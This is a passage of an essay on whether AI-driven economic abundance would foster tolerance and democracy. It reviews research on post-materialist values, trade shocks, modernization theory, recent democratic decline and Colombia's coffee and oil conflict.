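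Inglehart and Norris give Denmark as an example. In 2005 and 2006, after a newspaper printed cartoons of Muhammad, crowds burned Danish consulates abroad, but there was no backlash at home. The anti-Muslim Danish People's Party won 7 percent of the vote in 2004 and 27 percent in 2014, after the financial crisis. The Nazi vote rose even more steeply in the Depression, from under 3 percent in 1928 to 44 percent in 1933. Inglehart and Norris chose these cases to fit their argument, and they acknowledge that the 1930s also produced the New Deal in the United States. They call their conclusion tentative because they had tracked values by generation but had no data to track the xenophobic vote the same way.

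It is also unclear how much income people lost. The article sometimes describes real incomes as declining and sometimes as stagnant, and its chart of American salaries from 1991 to 2013 shows stagnation at every level of education. The difference matters for AI. If people turn against outsiders only when they become poorer, a government could prevent it by guaranteeing everyone their present income. That guarantee would not work if people also turn against outsiders when their own incomes stagnate while others get much richer.

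In *The Silent Revolution in Reverse*, Inglehart, Miller and Woods (2018) say that the process Inglehart had discovered in the 1970s was still at work but "moving in reverse". In the 2016 American election, pure materialists were nearly four times as likely to have voted for Donald Trump as for Hillary Clinton, while pure post-materialists were fourteen times as likely to have voted for Clinton. These figures show that values had come to divide the parties, but not that younger generations had become more materialist, as a reversal of the cohort effect would mean.

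### "Artificial Intelligence society"

Inglehart and Norris end their article by forecasting that rich countries are entering a phase they call "Artificial Intelligence society", in which output grows but the gains go almost entirely to people at the top. Their first reason is that computers can replace even highly educated workers, such as the lawyers who used to do legal research, and the share of people employed in high technology had not risen in thirty years. Their second is that markets for knowledge goods tend to have a single winner. A carmaker can sell a worse car at a lower price, but a copy of the best software costs almost nothing to make, so nobody has a reason to buy the second best.

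If governments leave this to the market, they predict that a tiny minority will control the economy while most people have precarious jobs "serving them as gardeners, waiters, nannies, and hairdressers". The main conflict would be between the top 1 percent and everybody else. They expect this to undermine growth, democracy and the tolerance that came with post-war security. They want governments to tax the richest more and pay for useful jobs in health care, education, research, the environment and the arts. They think that in the long run the other 99 percent will probably form a coalition to demand this. They point out that between 1989 and 2014, opinion moved towards favouring more equal incomes in four fifths of the 65 countries surveyed.

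Since 2017, AI has come to do much more of the work they had in mind, including most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Their forecast may even underestimate job losses, because it assumes that rich people will still need gardeners and nannies. Their hope of a coalition seems less well founded. They attribute twentieth-century equality to unions and workers' parties, which were strong because industry needed large numbers of workers. They say that AI removes this advantage, but they suggest no replacement except the vote.

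### Schäfer's critique

Norris and Inglehart developed their account of populism further in a 2019 book, *Cultural Backlash*. It argues that as societies become more liberal, older and more conservative people find themselves becoming a minority and respond by voting for authoritarian populists. On this view, support for these populists should fade as older generations die. Schäfer (2021) reran many of the book's analyses and concluded that the evidence does not support its argument.

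He first objects that the generations hardly differ. On the book's own 100-point scale of authoritarian values, Europeans born before 1946 score 69.3, baby boomers 65.8, the next generation 64.4 and millennials 62.9. All four scores are above the midpoint. The book's charts make the gap look like a clash because they set the average to zero, which puts one generation below the line and another above it. On the original scale, every generation agrees on average that gay people should be free to live as they wish.

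His second objection concerns votes. Young people are less likely to vote for authoritarian parties but more likely to vote for populist ones, and Schäfer found almost no difference between generations in support for parties that are both. After he adjusted for education, class and political attitudes, the youngest were the most likely to support these parties. But if growing up secure makes people more relaxed about immigration, comparing young and old people with the same views on immigration leaves out the effect the theory predicts. The simpler comparison, without those adjustments, still counts against the theory because it gives no reason to expect populism to fade as older generations die.

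Inglehart had already partly answered the first objection in his 2007 chapter. He wrote that people give every goal high marks when they can rate each one separately, and that differences appear only when they have to rank them. Schäfer's figures come from ratings, which could help explain why every generation seems to value both freedom and order. This is a better defense of the older finding about materialists and post-materialists than of the book, because voting also forces people to choose, and the generations barely differ in how they vote.

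Schäfer doesn't reject cultural explanations altogether. He found that opposition to immigration strongly predicts a vote for these parties, whatever the voter's generation. Yotam Margalit goes further. In an essay summarised in Equitable Growth's *Research-based perspectives on the connection between economic policy and rising support*, he argues that people turn to authoritarian populists mainly because they are anxious about cultural and demographic change, and that economic factors can't account for it.

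### What import competition did to people's attitudes

Economic loss and cultural anxiety are hard to separate in surveys because each can worsen the other. Some researchers have therefore studied economic losses that hit some places and not others for reasons unrelated to local opinion, such as those caused by China's rise as an exporter. In *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) attribute about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing jobs to that rise. Chinese competition hit towns that made furniture or textiles much harder than towns that made products China didn't yet export.

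Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *The Economic Determinants of the “Cultural Backlash”*, used this to study 15 West European countries between 1988 and 2008. They calculated how much Chinese competition each of 143 regions faced in the two years before a survey, based on the industries in which people there had worked before imports surged. They compared people only with others in the same country and year. A boom in a European region might both draw in imports and affect attitudes, so they used Chinese exports to the United States to isolate the part of the increase in imports that came from changes within China.

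People in harder-hit regions were less supportive of democracy and more willing to accept a strong leader unrestrained by parliament or elections. They were also more likely to think that immigrants undermine the country's culture, but no more likely to think that immigrants harm its economy. This suggests that economic losses can produce complaints that sound purely cultural. It also weakens Margalit's case, because survey evidence that cultural anxiety influenced a vote doesn't rule out an economic cause for that anxiety.

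The effects were modest. Support for democratic government was less than 0.2 points lower, on a scale six points wide, in regions with 340 euros more in new imports per worker, a typical difference. Colantone and Stanig found no effect on views about child-rearing, abortion, tradition or criminal punishment. If hardship triggered a general authoritarian reflex, as Inglehart and Norris suppose, it should have affected those views too.

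Ballard-Rosa, Jensen and Scheve (2018), in *Economic Decline, Social Identity, and Authoritarian Values in the United States*, surveyed Americans in 2017 and found that import competition was associated with more authoritarian values mainly in ethnically diverse areas. There, a large increase in exposure (two standard deviations) raised authoritarian values by about two thirds of a standard deviation and the chance of voting for Trump by 25 percentage points. Their explanation is that a good job gives a person status in the family and the community, and that members of a historically dominant group who lose this status may try to compensate by demanding that minorities conform.

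Trade with China made the importing countries richer overall, but some towns lost their main employers. AI could also make countries richer while displacing workers in many more occupations at once. If the harm from import competition came from lost income, governments could prevent similar harm by compensating people. But if Ballard-Rosa and colleagues are right that it came from lost status, a monthly payment would replace only the wage. The import studies can't show which loss caused the harm, because workers lost income and status together.

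### Growth or wealth

Inglehart's theory is about growing up with a high level of security, but the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman thinks the experience of getting ahead makes people tolerant. In *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006), he argues that when living standards rise for most people, a society becomes more tolerant, more generous to the poor, more open to talent and more democratic. When living standards stagnate, even a rich society tends to go backwards in these respects.

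Friedman starts with two comparisons people use to judge their income, one with what they and their families had in the past and the other with what the people around them have. There is plenty of evidence that people make both. He then states an assumption, that the two are substitutes, so someone who is doing well by one cares less about the other. Only the comparison with the past can favour everybody at once, and while it does, people mind less if others catch up with them.

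For example, suppose Anna's satisfaction is ln(a + b), where a is her income divided by the income she is used to and b is her income divided by her neighbours'. At first, both are 1. If her neighbours' income doubles and hers stays the same, b falls to 0.5 and her satisfaction falls by 0.29. If her own income had recently doubled, so that a was 2, the same fall in b would lower her satisfaction by only 0.18, and she would have less reason to resent her neighbours. But once she got used to the higher income, a would return to 1 and the loss would again be 0.29. The same would happen after a thousandfold increase in income.

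Hirsch, by contrast, had predicted that growth would sharpen the struggle for rank once people had met their basic needs. The two views are partly compatible, because Friedman's effect lasts only while most people are still getting ahead, which requires growth to reach the majority. In the five years to 2004, American output grew by 2.6 percent a year but the median income did not keep up with prices, and Friedman thought this put the country's values at risk.

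Friedman's main illustration is how Americans have treated immigrants. He describes anti-immigrant violence in the 1850s, agitation in the 1880s and 1890s, a welcome after 1900, harsh restriction in the 1920s, reform after the Second World War, and a new backlash in the 1980s and early 1990s. He links the hostile periods to stagnation, although he says it would be foolish to think the economy decided every turn. The 1920s fit badly, because average American incomes grew strongly for most of the decade, though many farmers struggled. We can't really test his thesis with this history, because there were so few turning points and so much else was happening at each one.

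The generational surveys count against a pure version of Friedman's view. Growth in Western Europe slowed sharply after 1973, yet people who had grown up in the boom were no more materialist in 2000 than in 1970. But every generation reacted to bad years, as Friedman would expect. Childhood security may shape people's private values for life, while their recent fortunes affect how they feel about immigrants and strong leaders. The European import study fits this division, since two years of import competition changed political attitudes but not views on abortion or child-rearing.

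Inglehart's theory implies that tolerance would outlast an AI boom, while Friedman's implies that it would fade as people got used to being rich. Under either theory, growth that only a minority can feel would produce little tolerance.

### Surveys from 2024 and 2025

Recent results do not fit either theory neatly. The Greek think tank diaNEOsis surveyed 1,200 people in Greece in spring 2025 for the latest World Values Survey. Greece had been recovering from its debt crisis since the previous round in 2017. People's sense of control over their lives had risen from 6 to 6.8 out of 10, and trust in parliament had risen by 15 percentage points. Yet diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026) reports that 17.7 percent approved of a strong leader unconstrained by parliament and elections, up 8.7 points from 2017, and that approval of military government had risen by the same amount.

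Nine in ten Greeks still thought democracy was a good way to govern, but only about 83 percent of those aged 18 to 35 did. The socialization hypothesis could explain this difference, because a Greek who was 30 in 2025 was a teenager when the crisis began. A single survey can't show whether these young people will keep their views. Some respondents also answered online, where people may be franker than with an interviewer at the door.

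Tolerance has recently fallen in the United States too. In the General Social Survey, acceptance of homosexual relations rose from 11 percent in 1973 to 62 percent in 2021, then fell to 55 percent in 2024. Part of the fall may come from a move to online interviews, and 55 percent is still higher than in any year before 2018. Some writers on AI alignment use the more liberal views of richer Americans to predict what most people would think under abundance. But richer Americans are also better educated, and their views may partly reflect having more than other people, which would not be possible for everyone even under abundance.

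New survey rounds should allow better comparisons between countries. The current World Values Survey round runs from 2024 to 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page, and the first country in the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* started interviewing in December 2025.

### Tolerance and cooperation

Even if security reliably made people tolerant, it might not make them more cooperative, since people can often be tolerant without giving anything up. Inglehart's data contain some clues about how the two are related. He measured how closely various attitudes correlate, across societies, with *self-expression values*, a broader group that includes post-materialism. A correlation of 1 would mean that an attitude rises and falls exactly with these values.

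| In societies with stronger self-expression values, people are | Correlation |
|---|---|
| more willing to have foreigners, homosexuals and people with AIDS as neighbours | 0.81 |
| more likely to have recycled something to protect the environment | 0.76 |
| less likely to say government should ensure that everyone is provided for | 0.69 |
| more likely to trust other people | 0.56 |

Recycling is a small example of real cooperation, because it takes effort and benefits everyone. Trust makes cooperation easier, though it is less closely linked to these values than tolerance is. In the third row, however, people in the more tolerant societies were less inclined to want the government to look after everybody. They may have needed it less, since many of them already lived in welfare states, but the figure doesn't support the idea that tolerance and willingness to share grow together.

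The history of political parties raises the same doubt. Inglehart and Norris say the post-materialist left cared intensely about cultural change but little about redistribution. From about 1983, party programmes in thirteen Western democracies gave more space to non-economic issues than to economic ones. Working-class voters who disliked the new causes moved to the right, and the coalition that had built the welfare state broke up. Inglehart and Norris conclude that post-materialism became "its own grave-digger", because it helped inequality grow and so undermined the security that had produced it. In these countries, people became more accepting of minorities while their governments did less to redistribute income. None of this shows what individuals do when cooperating costs them money. Experiments are better evidence of that than surveys.

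### How slowly childhood works

The cohort effect is also slow. Inglehart expected a delay of ten or fifteen years before the first people who had grown up in prosperity could vote. Suppose AI made everyone secure this year. Children now under eight would spend most of their childhood in security, and the oldest of them would become adults in ten years. If adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 80, people who grew up mostly in security would be about 16 percent of adults after 20 years and a majority only after 41. By then, output would be about 50 times today's if it grew by 10 percent a year, or more than 1,700 times at 20 percent, the growth rates Amodei considers. Leaders would change later still because they tend to be older than voters, and the whole process would take longer if AI also lengthened lives.

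Many adults in rich countries grew up secure, so some of the shift toward tolerance has already happened there, and abundance would add less. Someone who has never worried about food or shelter already takes survival for granted, and a thousandfold rise in income wouldn't change that much. If the theory holds outside the West, abundance would change values most in poor countries, provided the wealth reached them.

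Insecurity changes attitudes much faster than security does. In Western Europe, two years of import competition were enough to affect what people thought of democracy and immigrants. If AI removes jobs before governments have arranged another secure income, a hostile reaction could come within a few years, decades before a more tolerant generation. The effects would last longest for those who were children at the time. On Inglehart's theory, if a girl is ten when her parents lose their work, that insecurity may influence how she votes for the next sixty years, even if she is rich by thirty.

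## Rising national income and democracy

In 1959, the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset observed that richer countries were more likely to be democracies. He thought that industry, cities, wealth and education developed together and that democracy came with them. His article is the classic statement of *modernization theory*, the view that economic development tends to bring democracy and more liberal values. Lipset was mainly concerned with governments rather than the values Inglehart studied. Democracy depends on cooperation between rivals, because a government that loses an election has to give up power.

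Part of Lipset's explanation resembles Drexler's argument about resources. He thought the upper classes accept democracy once a country is so rich that some redistribution "does not make too much difference" to them. In *Economic Development and Democracy*, a review of the debate Lipset started, the political scientist Daniel Treisman (2020) objects that poor voters could choose to redistribute much more than that. If they could take everything, being very wealthy would give the rich no more reason to accept democracy.

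### Creating democracy and preserving it

In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) pointed out that rich countries could have become democratic in two ways. Economic development might bring down dictatorships. Or dictatorships might fall for reasons unrelated to income, such as a lost war or the death of a general, and the democracies that replaced them might survive only in rich countries. After enough decades, most rich countries would be democracies either way, but in the second case wealth would preserve democracy without helping to create it.

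To see which was right, they classified 135 countries as democracies or dictatorships in each year from about 1950 to 1990, leaving out six countries that got at least half their income from oil. The table gives the share of democracies and of dictatorships that ended in an average year. Incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. On this measure, income in the United States was $18,073 per person in 1990.

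| Income per person | Democracies ending per year | Dictatorships ending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 0.9% | 6.4% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Above $7,000 | 0% | 3.3% |

Democracies in the poorest group of countries had an expected lifespan of eight years. The richest country to lose its democracy was Argentina, with an income of $6,055 per person in 1975. Above that level, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years and none collapsed, even when their economies shrank. In poorer countries, 39 of 69 democracies fell.

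Przeworski and Limongi concluded that wealth preserves democracy but does not create it. Dictatorships became more stable again above $6,000 in income per person, and no level of income predicted when one would fall. They also warned against assuming that growth was the cause when a country became democratic after growing richer. If Taiwan's dictatorship had run a 2 percent risk of falling each year for reasons unrelated to growth, it would have had an even chance of disappearing between 1961 and 1995.

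The evidence that wealth preserves democracy is much stronger than the evidence that wealth doesn't create it. Up to an income of $6,000 per person, the rate at which dictatorships ended rose almost tenfold, as modernization theory would predict. The rate fell at higher incomes, but that finding rests on only 62 years of dictatorship and three transitions. Boix and Stokes (2003) challenged the claim that wealth doesn't create democracy, and the question is still disputed.

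Przeworski and Limongi explain why rich democracies last by imagining parties that can either accept election results or fight for a dictatorship that gives the winner all the country's income. They suggest that winning is worth less in a rich country because extra income matters less there, and that fighting does more harm because a rich economy takes longer to rebuild. The first reason isn't enough by itself because, as in Drexler's example, a bigger share can be worth just as much to the winner in a rich country as in a poor one. The second is a milder form of the condition Drexler's argument needed, that fighting would destroy the wealth. It gives people a motive to avoid civil war, but it is less of an obstacle to an elected president who can take control of the courts and the press without physical destruction.

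### Comparing a country with itself

The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but something in the two countries' histories might explain both differences. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, therefore asked whether Colombia becomes more democratic when Colombia becomes richer. To do this for 150 countries between 1960 and 2000, they estimated an equation of this form:

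democracy now = α × democracy five years ago + γ × log of income five years ago + country effect + year effect + error.

The country effect, which economists call a *fixed effect*, is a separate baseline for each country that accounts for everything about that country that doesn't change over time. The year effect accounts for whatever happens to all countries at once. γ therefore measures whether a country that grows faster than others then becomes more democratic relative to its own baseline.

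Suppose one country always scores 0.9 for democracy while its income doubles from $20,000 to $40,000, and another always scores 0.3 while its income doubles from $2,000 to $4,000. If we pool the four observations, higher income goes with more democracy. The correlation disappears when we compare each country only with itself over time, because neither became more democratic as it grew richer.

The real data showed much the same pattern. On a scale of democracy from 0 to 1 based on Freedom House ratings, adding country effects reduced γ from 0.072 to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035, making it indistinguishable from zero. On the Polity index, another widely used measure, γ fell from 0.053 to −0.006. Even the original effect was small. A γ of 0.072 means that a 10 percent rise in income adds less than 0.007 to a country's score over five years, compared with a gap of 0.5 between the United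 States and Colombia.

Acemoglu and colleagues believe that countries set off on different paths at critical moments in the past 500 years, such as when Europeans colonised them. Some paths led to both prosperity and democracy, and others to neither. Their follow-up paper, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, also found that, after accounting for such differences between countries, higher incomes don't stop democracies from turning into dictatorships. If that is right, the survival figures in the table also reflect history more than wealth.

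This explanation is incomplete, since Treisman calculates that countries' colonial histories and the origins of their legal systems account for less than a fifth of the variation in their type of government today. Also, if growth made every country more democratic at the same pace, the method would miss the effect, because the year effects would absorb the change and γ would still be zero. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that income drove the worldwide trend towards democracy, but their method is best suited to growth that reaches some countries and not others, whereas AI might raise incomes in most countries at once.

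### Longer periods and the departure of dictators

Starting in 1960 also makes an effect of income harder to find, because many rich countries were already fully democratic by then and couldn't score any higher however much they grew. *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix 2011) starts in 1820, when there were hardly any democracies. It keeps the country and year effects and still finds that income matters, with a coefficient of 0.124 in data taken every ten years. Acemoglu and colleagues had found no effect in data going back to 1875, but Boix points out that their test covered only about 25 countries.

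Boix estimates that doubling a country's income raises its democracy score by about 0.2 in the long run, on a scale from 0 to 1. But his coefficient applies to the logarithm of income, so the effect is closer to 0.14, which is still substantial. He also found that past income helps predict democracy, but past democracy doesn't help predict income. The effect of income shrinks once a country is developed and democratic, so his results give no reason to expect a thousandfold increase in wealth to make Denmark much more democratic.

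He also found that great powers influence whether other countries become democratic. After 1815, the conservative monarchies of the Holy Alliance put down liberal revolts across Europe. During the Cold War, the United States often backed dictators in poor countries because it feared revolution there, and it became more willing to support democracy after the Soviet Union collapsed. A country's own wealth may therefore do less for its democracy if the states that lead in AI prefer to deal with autocrats.

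In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, Treisman (2014) explains the conflicting results by arguing that development prepares a country for democracy but something else has to trigger the change. He found that the trigger is usually the ruler's departure. In ten-year data from countries that were not yet democracies, the long-run effect of income on democracy was 0.17 where the leader had left and 0.05 where he had stayed, and the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

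Treisman's main example is Spain under Francisco Franco. Between 1939 and 1975, income per person quadrupled and the number of telephones rose from 295,000 to 7.8 million, while the regime remained a brutal dictatorship. In the decade after Franco died, Spain rose by 17 points on Polity's 21-point scale. Treisman lists 21 autocratic leaders under whom income passed $6,000 in 1990 dollars. In 16 cases, the country became more democratic within about a decade after the leader left. The average rise was 8.1 points, compared with 1.1 for non-democracies generally.

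This would explain why studies of short periods find so little effect of income. In his 2020 review, Treisman estimates that a dictatorship with an income of $10,000 per person is 69 percentage points more likely than one with $1,000 to introduce at least minimally competitive elections within 20 years. For full liberal democracy, the difference is only 23 points. Income predicts almost nothing about either change over a single year.

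Fast growth pleases citizens and fills the treasury, so it helps whoever is in power, dictator or democrat, to stay there. But in the long run, the wealth it creates makes a dictatorship harder to pass on to a successor. Autocrats in power at the start of a rapid AI boom would therefore probably become more secure, and the new wealth might not threaten their regimes until they died.

### What rulers needed from their citizens

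Treisman thinks income is mostly a proxy for other changes that accompany development, and several of the mechanisms he reviews depend on rulers needing something from ordinary people. The effect of rising income on democracy may therefore depend on whether people or machines produce it.

Factory work made it easier for people to organize. Peasants lived scattered across the countryside, whereas factory workers could share grievances, form unions and strike. Historians disagree about how much this contributed to democracy, since strikers often wanted higher wages rather than the vote. Still, the ability to strike gave workers leverage, which Amodei fears AI will remove.

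Rulers also needed soldiers, and when they had to recruit mass armies from the cities, extending political rights was one way to win the recruits' support. Armies that relied mainly on autonomous weapons would need fewer recruits, and a government using such weapons against a crowd wouldn't have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire.

Rulers' need for taxes gave people with property similar influence. Land is easy to tax because nobody can move it. As wealth shifted towards money and skills, which people can hide or take abroad, rulers had to offer taxpayers some say in how to spend the revenue. AI could partly reverse this. Large data centres, like farms, are hard to hide, and a government that drew most of its revenue from a few dozen of them wouldn't need millions of people to declare their incomes honestly. It would still have to bargain with the companies that ran them, but this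 would give influence to the companies, not the public.

Development also created a middle class of business owners and professionals who wanted legal and political rights to protect what they had. Growth from AI could preserve this class if many people owned shares in the companies or machines that produced the wealth. Doctors and engineers who had lost their professions and lived on a state allowance would be in a weaker position, because a government could cut off their income more easily than when they earned it with their skills.

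Education is the link between national income and democracy most likely to survive AI-driven abundance. It teaches people to organise, creates a market for newspapers, and produces students, who have started many revolutions. Treisman cites an estimate by Murtin and Wacziarg that the spread of primary schooling accounts for half the worldwide increase in democracy between 1870 and 2000. A country made rich by AI could easily afford good schools for everyone. But British industrialists campaigned for public schools in the nineteenth century because they needed skilled workers, and that motive would disappear if AI did the work. Governments can also use schools for their own ends. Treisman cites a study by Cantoni and colleagues which found that a new Chinese curriculum in the 2000s made students more sceptical of "unconstrained democracy".

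Jobs that require initiative may also encourage people to value autonomy and demand a say in government, as Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel argued. People with more free time might develop the same values through hobbies and clubs, but nobody has tested this on a whole society that doesn't need to work.

With AI-driven growth, people would clearly still be comfortable, and a civil war would still destroy a lot of wealth. Education and a middle class could also survive if governments chose to preserve them. But growth of this kind would weaken the pressure on rulers that came from their need for labour, soldiers and broad taxation. Treisman thinks the mechanisms that bring about democracy also protect it afterwards, so existing democracies would lose some of their protection too.

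### Singapore and China

Treisman found that only three kinds of country had ever had an income above about $25,000 per person: developed democracies, dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. Lipset's theory easily explains the oil states, since they got rich without most of the social changes he described. Singapore is harder to explain because it has no oil and depends on a skilled, well-educated workforce. Przeworski and Limongi's model, using income alone, gave it a 99 percent chance of being a democracy in 1990, but the same party has governed since before independence.

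Singapore shows that a government can make its people rich, educate them and depend on their work without ever losing an election. But it is one small city-state with an unusually capable government, and its regime is far milder than most dictatorships. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places Singapore just inside the more democratic half of the world's countries for 2025, in the same range as Malaysia and Armenia.

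China may be a much larger exception. Treisman argued in 2020 that it wasn't one yet, because its income was still below $15,000 in 2016, and dictatorship is quite common at that level. He also warned that dictatorships with booming economies can look safer than they are. President Suharto of Indonesia seemed secure in 1996, after income had tripled under his rule, but protests during a financial crisis forced him out two years later, and Indonesia became a democracy.

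However, China has already changed leaders once since it reached middle income. When Xi Jinping took over from Hu Jintao in 2012, income per person had passed $6,000, the level used in Treisman's list of dictators. Most countries on that list became more democratic in the decade after their leader changed, but China became more repressive, and Nord and colleagues rank it among the least democratic tenth of countries. A better test will come when Xi leaves. But if AI has replaced much of China's workforce by then, Franco's Spain will be a poor guide, because China's citizens will have less leverage than Spaniards had in 1975, even though their country will be richer.

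### Democratic decline in rich countries

Until a few years ago, the record of rich democracies looked very reassuring. Treisman updated the old threshold on the political science site Good Authority, reporting that no democracy had ever failed with an income above $22,000 per person, or after surviving for 65 years. Treisman (2023) concluded in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy* that the chance of democracy breaking down in the United States was extremely low.

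The newest data come from V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political systems. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections and the limits on a government's power, such as independent courts. The United States' score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 (plausible range 0.51 to 0.62). Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly observations since 1789 show a larger one-year drop.

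Nord and colleagues no longer classify the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than 50 years. They now call it an electoral democracy, meaning that it holds free and fair elections but has weaker limits on its government. They also find that Italy and the United Kingdom are becoming less democratic. The number of liberal democracies worldwide fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025. In Western Europe and North America, the share of people living in a liberal democracy fell from 82 to 42 percent in a single year, mostly because the United States changed category.

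None of the countries in that region has become a dictatorship, so Treisman's forecast has not failed. V-Dem's steering committee also points out that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. But the American election scores for 2025 are little reassurance, because V-Dem rates the conduct of elections only in years when they take place, so those scores describe the 2024 election. The ratings of the November 2026 midterms will be a better test.

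Hungary is a clearer warning. It is a member of the European Union and much richer than Argentina was in 1975, but Nord and colleagues classified it as an electoral autocracy in 2025, meaning that its elections were not free and fair enough to count as democratic. Przeworski and Limongi defined democracy differently, so Hungary isn't strictly an exception to their finding, but it suggests that a rich country can lose much of what people value in democracy without a coup.

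This is roughly what we would expect from their explanation. Wealth makes people reluctant to risk a civil war, but a leader who already holds office can censor the press and ignore parliament while the economy carries on as usual. In the United States, freedom of expression and limits on the executive declined most. Wealth still seems to protect rich countries against a sudden end to elections, but it protects other parts of democracy less well.

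The source of the wealth may also matter. *Why Democracies Survive*, an analysis of democratic breakdown and survival between 1920 and 2019, expresses confidence that affluent democracies will last, with a few exceptions such as Turkey, but only if their wealth comes from industry and not from rents, such as income from oil or minerals. AI-made wealth would come from producing things, as industrial wealth does, but like a rent, it could reach its owners without much work by anyone else. If the resemblance to a rent is close, the historical record of rich democracies doesn't cover AI-made wealth.

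Income distribution also seems to affect which democracies decline. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers, reports research in which inequality predicted the erosion of democracy in this century better than wealth, growth or the age of the democracy did. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) suggests that people who see the economy as unfair become cynical about the whole system and less committed to its rules. Inequality might partly be a proxy for something else, such as polarisation, and studies of earlier military coups gave mixed results about its role. But if the finding holds, a country whose output rose tenfold while most of the gains went to the owners of AI could be richer than any democracy that has failed and still be at greater risk of democratic erosion than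 it is today.

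## Coffee and oil in Colombia's civil war

Colombia offers a cleaner test of whether it matters that wealth comes from people's work, a question the record of democracies doesn't settle. Its two largest exports differed in how much labor they needed. Most Colombian coffee grows on hillsides where workers have to pick it by hand, while oil wells need few workers. The prices of both changed sharply during the civil war, for reasons mostly outside Colombia.

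Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used these changes to separate two ways income can affect violence. Under the *opportunity cost effect*, higher wages reduce violence because fighting means giving up more pay. The *rapacity effect* is that violence increases when there is more wealth to seize. Higher income can have both effects at once, so whether it brings peace depends on which is stronger.

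### The war and the data

The war began with a communist insurgency in the 1960s. By the 1990s, the government was fighting two left-wing guerrilla armies, the FARC and the smaller ELN. Landowners and drug traffickers had also organised right-wing paramilitary groups to resist guerrilla extortion, and these often cooperated with the army. Both the guerrillas and the paramilitaries recruited rural workers. The paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the official minimum wage, and former ELN fighters said they had received salaries too. The FARC seldom paid regular wages but gave its members food and clothing, which in hard times could be reason enough to join.

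Dube and Vargas had records of more than 21,000 violent events in 978 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. The records came from 25 newspapers and from Catholic priests, who reported on remote places that journalists rarely covered. They asked whether violence rose more in municipalities that grew a lot of coffee than in others when the coffee price fell, and more in oil municipalities when the oil price rose. Like Acemoglu and colleagues, they gave each place its own baseline.

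The method works only if Colombian violence didn't affect coffee and oil prices. That was a safe assumption for oil, since Colombia sold less than 1 percent of the world's oil exports. But it was the second-largest coffee exporter for most of the period, so fighting in its coffee regions could have reduced the harvest and raised the world price. Dube and Vargas therefore used only the changes in the coffee price that they could predict from the coffee exports of Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. The price collapse after 1997, for example, came mainly from new planting in Brazil and Vietnam.

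### What happened when the prices changed

Between 1997 and 2003, the price that Colombian coffee growers received roughly halved. Dube and Vargas report this as a 68 percent fall because they measured it in logarithms. Comparing coffee municipalities with places that grew no coffee, they estimate that the fall caused 18 percent more guerrilla attacks per year in the average coffee municipality, 31 percent more paramilitary attacks, 22 percent more clashes and 14 percent more casualties. This comes to about 1,000 additional deaths over seven years.

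These percentages are somewhat low because each is the effect of the whole price fall divided by the seven years of the slump. The underlying estimates imply that the average coffee municipality would have about 0.63 more guerrilla attacks a year at 2003 prices than at 1997 prices. The average for all municipalities over the whole period was 0.49 attacks a year.

Household surveys support the opportunity cost explanation. In the average coffee municipality, each 1 percent fall in the coffee price lowered rural wages by 0.56 percent and working hours by 0.43 percent, compared with elsewhere. At that rate, the whole slump would have lowered wages by about a third and hours by about a quarter.

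Oil had the opposite effect. Its price almost quadrupled between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in the average oil municipality rose by 14 percent, again averaged over the boom years. Wages and hours there did not change measurably, but the boom raised municipal revenue by about 5 percent, because the law gave each municipality a share of oil royalties in proportion to its production. The paramilitaries also kidnapped more politicians and community leaders.

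Armed groups had several ways to take the money. In one municipality, paramilitaries made officials award public contracts to firms the paramilitaries had chosen, then took 30 percent of the contracts' value from those firms. Others murdered mayors to gain access to town budgets. Armed groups also stole crude oil, and one journalist reported that the country's main pipeline had so many holes that people called it "the flute".

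The oil result is narrower than the coffee result, since the oil boom had no clear effect on guerrilla attacks, clashes or total casualties. Dube and Vargas think geography explains this. Only 39 municipalities produced oil, and paramilitaries already dominated most of the oil region, whereas 536 municipalities grew coffee and both sides operated near them. Coal and gold fit this explanation, because guerrillas controlled the areas that produced them and guerrilla attacks increased when their prices rose. Sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco mostly followed the coffee pattern, though the data on those crops were weaker.

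The evidence counted against three other explanations. Ruined coffee farmers don't seem to have brought drug gangs in by switching to coca, the raw material of cocaine, because satellite images showed no extra coca in coffee municipalities. The army doesn't seem to have left coffee regions as tax revenue fell, because it attacked armed groups there more often. Oil towns probably hadn't hired paramilitaries as guards, because paramilitary massacres of civilians rose there, and the rise in attacks was no greater where the paramilitaries' political allies controlled the council.

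Dube and Vargas had no direct data on how many people joined the armed groups or how much those groups stole, so they could show only that in coffee areas wages and violence moved in opposite directions, and that in oil areas royalties and violence rose together. Poverty might also have made coffee workers angrier at the government, which would produce the same pattern.

### A small model of work and plunder

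Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, explain why the two kinds of income should have opposite effects. In their model, people can work in one of two industries or live by seizing what others produce. One industry relies mainly on labour and the other mainly on capital. When the labour-intensive industry becomes more profitable, wages rise and people leave plunder for work. A boom in the capital-intensive industry creates more to steal without raising wages to match, so more people turn to plunder.

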